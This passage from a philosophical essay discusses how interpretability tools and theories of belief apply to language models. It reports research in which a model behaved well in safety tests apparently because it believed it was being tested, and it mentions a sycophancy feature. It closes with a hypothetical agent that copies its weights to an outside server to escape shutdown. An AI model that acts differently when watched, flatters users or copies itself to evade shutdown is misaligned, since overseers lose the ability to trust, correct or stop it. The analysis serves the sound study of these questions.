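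These experiments still involve radical interpretation, because the researchers decide what the state they planted represents. They call a state "lightning" because the model was in it when they mentioned lightning, and they count a report as correct if it contains the same word. They can establish only that certain states and certain words occur together. This still helps an interpreter test, for at least some states, whether a model's words express them.

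### Activation oracles

Other researchers train a second model to describe the activations of the first. Pan and colleagues (2024) called the task of answering questions about latent (internal) states LatentQA. They used conversations in which an assistant had instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate. They gave the second model the assistant's activations and trained it to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?", taking the correct answers from the instructions.

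Karvonen and colleagues trained translators on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles. An oracle is a copy of the model under study, with some further training. Its prompt contains a question and a few placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the length of h:

new activation = h + |h| × v / |v|.

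If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9).

The oracles trained on about a million examples, including questions about instructions, yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and exercises in predicting the text before or after the words that the activations came from. The researchers then tested whether the oracles could find things that the input text did not contain. In one test, they used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The best earlier methods for reading a model's internals found the word 4% of the time, and an oracle found it 21% of the time after a single question.

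The result is impressive because the oracles had never trained on activations from models altered in this way, but 21% is far from reliable. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of some oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention a concept can also mislead. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether an oracle can put it into words.

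People chose the training labels, so an oracle could do well by predicting which labels they would choose instead of describing what the model represents. The reporter in the bridge example similarly predicts the inspector's answers.

### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

A translator can also give right answers without learning anything about the other model's thoughts. If a model has just read "the United States", its activations probably reveal those words. The translator could recover them, which researchers call text inversion, and then use its own general knowledge to answer "the dollar" to a question about currency.

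In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the original text and the question, but no activations. This text-only model averaged 64% with Llama and 68% with Ministral, another language model, on six kinds of factual question that earlier researchers had used to evaluate translators. Translators trained on LatentQA averaged 64% with Llama and 61% with Ministral. A translator's score on these questions therefore can't show that it has read anything from the activations except the text.

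A better test needs facts that only the model under study knows. Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of people who don't exist, then gave them other text about those people and asked translators about the resulting activations. In one set of biographies, a person's country and tastes fitted the name. In another, the researchers shuffled these details among the people. In a third, they invented both the names and the details. The scores for country of origin with Llama were:

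| Biographies | Text only | Trained translator |
|---|---|---|
| Details fit the names | 36% | 72% |
| Details shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Everything invented | 0% | 0% |

The translator did well only when it could guess the country from the name. With the shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original, stereotyped details better than the ones the other model had learned.

Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, training the translator on invented biographies that the other model had not been trained on. A faithful translator should have got nothing right, since the other model did not contain these facts. The translator named a person's favourite food correctly 45% of the time, so its supposed descriptions of the other model included information from its own training.

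These were models with about 8 billion weights, and later translators have done somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the shuffled biographies. In open models, their oracles found about 14% of the details, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles found 35%. The low scores may be partly due to the models under study. These models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people correctly but were close to chance when the same questions required a yes or no, so the facts may not have been clearly present in their activations.

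The clearest way to rule out text inversion is to keep the text fixed and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with three models that had the same origin but had each learned to hint at a different secret word. When the researchers gave all three the same text and applied one translator to their activations, the translator produced three different answers. Since the text was identical, the translator must have picked up something that training had changed in each model.

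### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

The translator in that experiment had learned in a way that needs few labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two networks together. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a short English description z, and a reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The researchers measured success by

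fraction of variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the fraction of the error removed is 0.7. The systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. Let σ be a rule that exchanges "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. Suppose one applies σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and again to everything the reconstructor reads. The exchanges cancel out:

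reconstructor(σ(σ(z))) = reconstructor(z).

The error is the same as before, although every description of a rabbit now mentions a mouse. This is the permutation argument again, and it works for any reversible scrambling of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their measure of error doesn't require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

The way training begins keeps the descriptions in ordinary English. Another Claude model summarizes the text leading up to each activation, and both networks first learn from these summaries. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting from the style of the summaries. These summaries serve as labels, and they describe the text rather than the model's thoughts about it.

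Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can score well on reconstruction by identifying an activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the rest with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that it changed the reconstruction. An earlier result with a similar system supports their distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

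The descriptions contain information that is hard to get by asking the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by native speakers of nine other languages. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was better at naming the writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The activations must therefore contain clues to the writer's native language, but the model may not have inferred the language from them. The verbalizer, which is also a language model, could have done so instead.

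Fraser-Taliente and colleagues know that their descriptions often contain invented details. They recommend looking for recurring themes, treating these as hypotheses, and checking them by other means. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, and the descriptions suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model finished with a rhyme about a mouse. In another, an early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

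Such checks are hardest where the descriptions would be most useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes attributed to Claude an unspoken belief that it was being tested. There is no record of what Claude really believed to compare them with, so the researchers varied the situation. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers made a prompt more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would vary in the same way.

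Removing a state can reveal more about what it does. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens during some safety tests. When they removed the corresponding directions from the activations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. Its good behaviour had therefore depended on the state, which was doing more than registering the style of the prompt. This is what one would expect if the model had behaved well because it believed it was being tested. It is less clear that the belief was about a test, because the same words might have appeared in the lens if the model had taken the scenario for fiction.

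## Whether there is a fact for the interpreter to find

Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's good behaviour in some safety tests depended on a state associated with words such as "fake". Whether that state was a belief depends partly on what a belief is. If having a belief depends only on how a system would behave, an interpreter who knew everything the system would do would have all the relevant facts, but if it depends on inner states, she could still be wrong about what the system believes.

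### A language model and a table of its replies

Two systems that behave identically illustrate the difference. The first is a language model that answers questions about rail journeys. Its operators have removed all randomness, so it always gives the same reply to the same conversation. Researchers have found states in it that track which lines are open. When they alter the state for the York to Leeds line, the model changes its advice about every journey that uses that line.

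The second system is a table of stored replies, which an engineer built by running the model on every possible conversation in which a passenger sends up to ten messages. When someone types a message, a simple program looks up the whole conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Up to the tenth message, the table gives exactly the replies the model would give, even in conversations that nobody will ever have.

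The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine of this kind, which others named Blockhead, to show that something could behave intelligently without being intelligent. Nobody could build one for ordinary conversation. Even if there were only 1,000 possible messages, ten-message conversations alone would need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, entries.

### Patterns in behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Daniel Dennett's version begins with three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One could work from its physical make-up or from its design, but both are far too complicated to be practical. The third way, which he calls the intentional stance, is to treat the computer as an opponent who wants to win. As Byrne reports in *Interpretivism*, Dennett came to hold that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour one can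 reliably predict by taking this stance, and that the system's beliefs are those in the most predictive interpretation.

In his essay *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that beliefs can be more than convenient fictions because some patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. Suppose each lamp in a row of 1,000 is either on or off. A complete list of their states has 1,000 entries, but "ten on, ten off, repeating, except for lamps 37 and 512" fits on one line. The pattern is real because a description much shorter than the list captures it. Dennett thought of beliefs and desires as patterns of this kind in behaviour. He accepted that two observers could describe the same behaviour with different patterns, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which observer was right.

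Byrne's more exact version of the view is that a subject believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter with the appropriate information would be disposed to attribute that belief to the subject. The interpreter can't start out knowing the subject's attitudes, or the claim would be empty. The definition assumes that the interpreter has beliefs, so it does not explain belief in other terms. Byrne compares it to the view that something is morally good if and only if an ideally impartial observer would judge it good.

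Byrne then argues against this view. A man walking alone in a forest sees a rabbit in the grass, gives no sign of it, and soon forgets it. An interpreter who had watched his every movement would have no reason to attribute a belief about a rabbit to him. But he did have one, since he would have mentioned the rabbit if he had met a hunter a moment later. So the interpreter has to know both what the man did and what he would have done. Byrne objects that no ordinary observer or visiting anthropologist knows this, and that any argument for the view must start from what idealized versions of them could find out.

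An interpreter can test the rail model for such dispositions by rerunning it, which removes much of the difficulty in the case of machines. Being able to run these tests doesn't give her a reason to accept interpretationism, and Byrne could find no clear argument for it in Dennett or Davidson.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) replaces the ideal interpreter with three tests of a good explanation. Its predictions should be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to work out. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails the second test, because nobody can say independently when the apple will want to fall. The explanation that a woman buys coffee because she wants some does well on all three. For example, it predicts that she will stop after several cups and may want more tomorrow.

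Under these tests, someone can be wrong about whether a system has beliefs. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, used simple rules to turn people's remarks into replies. Lederman and Mahowald say that even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, the better explanation of its behavior would be that it is a lookup table, since this predicts its blunders.

A description of the giant table's entries predicts its replies perfectly, but nobody could use that description to work out what the table will print next. The interpreter can easily predict the next reply by assuming that the table believes the line from York to Leeds is closed and wants the passenger to reach Manchester. This explanation fits the table's replies exactly as well as the model's. An interpretationist who goes by behaviour alone must therefore credit both with the same beliefs and desires.

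Many people find it absurd that a lookup table could have beliefs. An interpretationist can accept that one does and give little weight to intuitions about a machine with 10³⁰ entries, or she can let the interpreter look inside. Byrne discusses Christopher Peacocke's case of a computer on Mars that controls a human body using a vast list of what a typical human would do in each situation. Peacocke denied that the body has any attitudes. Byrne allows that an interpreter might need to know such inner facts, but he finds Peacocke's verdict debatable. He suspects that the Martians and the distance make the case misleading, since it shouldn't matter if the computer were shrunk and put inside the body's head. But if inner facts can overrule behaviour, interpretationists need to specify which ones.

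### Names that a model invents

Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to solve a puzzle about reference. They first defend a rival view, on which a language model is a technology for passing on human knowledge, like a library or a photocopier, and has no attitudes of its own. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biography's author did, even if the page blew into the machine by accident.

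Lederman and Mahowald argue that sentences nobody has written before can also inherit their meaning from human writing. They give the example of a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the name comes from human writing and the program reliably preserves the grammar. They argue that language models similarly preserve whatever makes their training text understandable.

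Names that a model invents can't get their reference from its training data. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and state true facts about that person under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If the model did the task properly, nobody had used the name for him in its training data, so it can't have copied the reference. On a standard theory, which Lederman and Mahowald take from Kripke, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone. If the model has intentions, its intention to refer to Robespierre would explain why the name refers to him.

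The invented name might instead refer to the person described because whoever wrote the prompt intended it to. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt. They treat the case as some evidence that models have intentions, but acknowledge that one could deny that the name refers to anyone.

The argument does not extend to the table. If a passenger asked for a new name for the route through Sheffield, the table would print the same name as the model. But the engineer recorded that name from the model, so the name could refer to the route as a photocopied name does, without the table intending anything.

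### States with the right content and role

Representationalists say that a belief requires more than a pattern in behaviour. To believe that the line from York to Leeds is closed, a system must have an internal state with that content, and the state must do what beliefs do, such as combine with goals to produce action. The four standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are one attempt to say when a state in a language model comes close enough to count as a belief.

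On this view, the rail model is a good candidate for having the belief and the table is not. One state in the model affects its advice about every journey over the line, whereas each entry in the table determines only one reply. An engineer who wanted the table to treat the line as open would therefore have to rewrite every entry in which the closure matters.

Dennett has a well-known counterexample to representationalism. A chess programmer said of a rival program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark usefully described how the program played, but the program contained no explicit rule to that effect, and the tendency came from the rest of its calculations. A representationalist can call this a habit rather than a belief. Chalmers draws a similar distinction when discussing a feature that a sparse autoencoder found in a Claude model, which was active when the model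 was sycophantic. A model can flatter its users without having a concept of flattery, so the feature might mark a trait rather than something the model was thinking about.

Lederman and Mahowald mention two further attractions of interpretationism. People in ancient times correctly attributed beliefs to one another while holding false theories about the body, and aliens with very different insides could presumably have beliefs too. Neither point refutes representationalism. People can recognize beliefs without knowing what they are, just as they recognized water long before anyone knew its chemistry, and representationalism does not require the internal state to be made of any particular material.

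### Attitudes without minds

Chalmers thinks researchers can often avoid this dispute. In his view, there are several notions close to belief (belief1, belief2 and so on), and arguments about which of them is really belief are at least partly about how to use the word. Researchers can define the generalized attitudes that even a thermostat might have, then investigate which systems have them.

A goal could be whatever outcome a system's behaviour reliably brings about. By that definition, the model and the table both have the goal of getting passengers to their destinations. If a goal must be an internal state that drives behaviour across many situations, only the model could have one. A researcher has to say which definition she is using, and once she does, the two answers no longer conflict.

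One objection is that if thermostats have goals, saying that an AI system has them is uninformative. Another is that attitudes are unnecessary, because an algorithm already predicts everything a system will do. Chalmers concedes that algorithmic explanations often predict better. But they can be too long for people to follow, they don't give the system's reasons, and they can miss generalizations. For example, a reader could not learn from a complete trace of the rail model's arithmetic in one conversation that the model sends everyone through Sheffield when the Leeds line is closed. She would need a description that covers many conversations.

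Generalized attitudes still need content. A thermostat's state could represent the temperature of the room or only that of its own sensor, and dropping the requirement that it have a mind does not determine which.

### Taking observation at face value

Others see no need to weaken the ordinary notions. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, as follows:

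1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things has beliefs. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.
3. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They regard the first premise as a simple observation that requires no theory of mind. The links in the second premise have to be reasonable inferences, but they don't have to hold in every possible case.

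Cappelen and Dever answer Block in the same way. His machine is a problem for anyone who thinks that having a mind consists in behaving in the right way, but they claim only that behaviour is strong evidence of a mind. Someone who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife has good reason to think Jones is the murderer, even though he might be innocent. Similarly, a passenger who chatted with the table would have good evidence that it had beliefs, though learning how it worked might overturn that evidence. To use the example against language models, a sceptic would have to identify what the table lacks, then show that minds need it and that language models lack it too.

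Cappelen and Dever's argument relies on people's ability to recognize minds, which they estimate to be well over 99% reliable. People are rarely wrong about whether a neighbour or a refrigerator can think, but these are easy cases, and success with them reveals little about how well people judge systems trained to continue human writing. Cappelen and Dever consider the objection that people may be recognizing other humans rather than minds, and reply that readers also attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This is weak evidence of reliability, because an author can stipulate that a creature has a mind.

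Cappelen and Dever also deny that studying a network's internals can settle what it thinks. They argue first that a mental process need not be visible inside the system. Suppose a woman's brain contains a module for the rules of grammar. She normally builds sentences with quick shortcuts, and the module's only role is to train those shortcuts when she is idle. Cappelen and Dever would say that she follows the rules whenever she speaks, although a brain scan at that moment would show only the shortcuts. A linguist who corrected her could even replace the module, and then part of what made her a rule-follower would be outside her head.

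They also argue that finding a pattern is not enough to show what it represents. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever a person thought about Aristotle, this would not show that the person was thinking about Argentina. Researchers make a similar mistake if they find the image that most excites a unit, decide that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the unit represents snouts.

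The objection is weaker against evidence from interventions. When researchers changed Othello-GPT's internal state for one square, it chose moves that suited the altered board, which is much better evidence than a resemblance. Cappelen and Dever allow that findings about a system's internals, combined with philosophical argument, could support conclusions about content. An interpreter might need such findings for the rail systems, because if she can have only ten-message conversations with them, she has to look inside to discover which one is the table.

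### Whether the replies mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. They conclude that the name "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. Lederman and Mahowald also hold that reference normally depends on intentions, but they take the apparent fact that the name refers to someone as evidence of intentions.

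To show that intentions matter, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually the kind of bat used in sports, and everyone else assumes that this is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the other reading was more natural for her audience.

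On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour, and it doesn't have to be a conscious thought. If a woman says "bat" because her concept of the animal led her to speak, she refers to the animal. Their argument therefore depends on what goes on inside a language model, and they give several reasons to think that it contains no such connection. A model converts the letters of "bat" into the same numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training teaches it only to predict pieces of text. The same design can also process images or proteins, and they doubt that anything in the network represents its data as language.

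The point about "bat" is true only of the model's input. Later layers combine the input numbers with information from earlier words, so the activations at "bat" can differ between "from the roof of the cave hung a bat" and "the batsman dropped his bat". Researchers have changed which word a model produces by changing such activations, for example when they swapped soccer for rugby. These look like connections between internal representations and behaviour.

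Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that any set of activations can be interpreted in many ways. They imagine that the people who wrote the training data spoke a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings. If the text had the same statistical properties, the model would probably have learned the same weights.

An externalist would say that two identical language models could mean different things because different communities wrote their training text, just as two identical copies of Othello-GPT could track different squares. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word's meaning from other people also requires an intention. As Kripke pointed out, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. The dispute depends on whether a model can implicitly intend to use a word as its source did. Because Hattiangadi and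 Schoubye define implicit intentions in terms of internal representations and their effects, experiments on those effects are relevant to that question.

If their conclusion is right, the rail model's replies are as meaningless as the table's. They say such replies are useful because people give them "ersatz meaning". A passenger who reads "Change at Sheffield" treats it as if a competent speaker had written it. She can learn the route this way, but an interpreter could not take the reply to express a belief.

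### Prediction and control

The passenger has no reason to care whether she is using the model or the table. Pragmatists take a similar view of interpretation in general. They ask only that an explanation predict what a system will do and help people control it. Lederman and Mahowald quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote in 1979 that ascribing attitudes to a machine is useful when it helps people understand its behaviour or "how to repair or improve it". Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations of one small network, but this need not worry a pragmatist as long as some of them are useful.

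But two explanations can fit every test so far and still predict different behavior in new conditions. The rail systems differ as soon as a passenger sends an eleventh message, because the table has no entry for it. The same problem can arise with goals. An AI agent that keeps a company's accounts might report each mistake it finds in its own work, either because it wants the accounts to be right or because it wants its supervisor's approval. Both readings predict that it will report its mistakes as long as the supervisor checks everything and values honesty, but they make different predictions about what it will do when it is sure that nobody will check.

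This is underdetermination, and more evidence can reduce it. Let reading A predict that the agent will report an unchecked mistake 95% of the time, and reading B 20% of the time. Each report then favours A by

0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 to 1,

and three independent reports favour it by 4.75³, or about 107 to 1. A single failure to report favours B by 0.80 / 0.05, or 16 to 1. These figures assume that the agent really believes nobody is checking. If it suspects a test, both readings again predict that it will report the mistake. A pragmatist who wants to rely on the agent without supervision therefore has a practical reason to find out which reading is right.

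Other readings are harder to separate. "She wants to win and plays well" and "she wants to lose and is terrible at it" predict the same chess moves in every position. If the player is a program with separate parts for its goal and its planning, though, an engineer could test the two readings by replacing the planner with one known to choose the best way to achieve any goal it is given. The program should then keep winning if the first reading is right and start losing if the second is. If the program has no such parts, this experiment is impossible. The interpreter might still prefer the first reading on grounds of charity, or she might regard the choice as conventional, like Davidson's choice between temperature scales.

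### What all acceptable interpretations share

When an interpreter can't narrow the acceptable interpretations to one, she can choose to assert only what is true on all of them. This applies Lewis's cautious option for Karl to one claim at a time. Byrne suggests a similar treatment of two physically identical people in identical surroundings, where it is indeterminate whether they believe something. The interpreter should say that both indeterminately believe it, rather than credit only one of them with the belief.

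For a case that matters to safety, imagine that a company plans to shut down an AI agent on Friday. On Thursday, the agent copies its weights to an outside server and sets the copy to start on Saturday. After studying the records, investigators are left with three interpretations:

| Interpretation | What the agent ultimately wants | Why it made the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | To keep running | It expects the shutdown to end its existence. |
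| Unfinished job | To finish a long task that a user gave it | It expects the shutdown to interrupt the task. |
| Misunderstanding | To do what the company wants | It thinks the company wants its service to continue after the shutdown. |

The investigators can say that the agent expected the shutdown and made the copy so that it would be running on Saturday. This is true on all three interpretations, and it gives the company good reason to disable the copy and cut off the agent's access to outside servers.

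An interpreter can't assert that the agent wants to keep running for its own sake, because this is true only on the first interpretation, and can't deny it, because that interpretation is still acceptable. The interpreter can say that the agent has one of the three goals, but not which one.

The claim they have to leave out, that the agent wants to survive, would affect what the company does next. A clear instruction not to make copies should be enough if the agent misunderstood, and letting it finish its task might be enough if it was worried about the task. Neither would remove its motive if it wants to survive. The company could also get new evidence by trying these measures in a secure copy of the environment. If the agent finished its task, received a clear instruction and still tried to copy itself, it would be hard to maintain that it had misunderstood or was worried about the task.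 The claim that it wants to survive might then be true on every remaining interpretation.

The results also depend on which interpretations the investigators allow as candidates. If they allow the indifferent planner from the chess example, on which the agent wants nothing and just acts as it does, they can't say that it made the copy for a purpose. If they allow permuted readings, they can't even say that its expectation was about the shutdown. They could then make only claims that mention no attitudes, such as that a copy will start on Saturday. To say more, they have to exclude these readings by appealing to charity, the agent's training or its internal states. But they can also leave out too many interpretations. If nobody had thought of the unfinished job or the misunderstanding, the investigators would have concluded from the same evidence that the agent wanted to survive.
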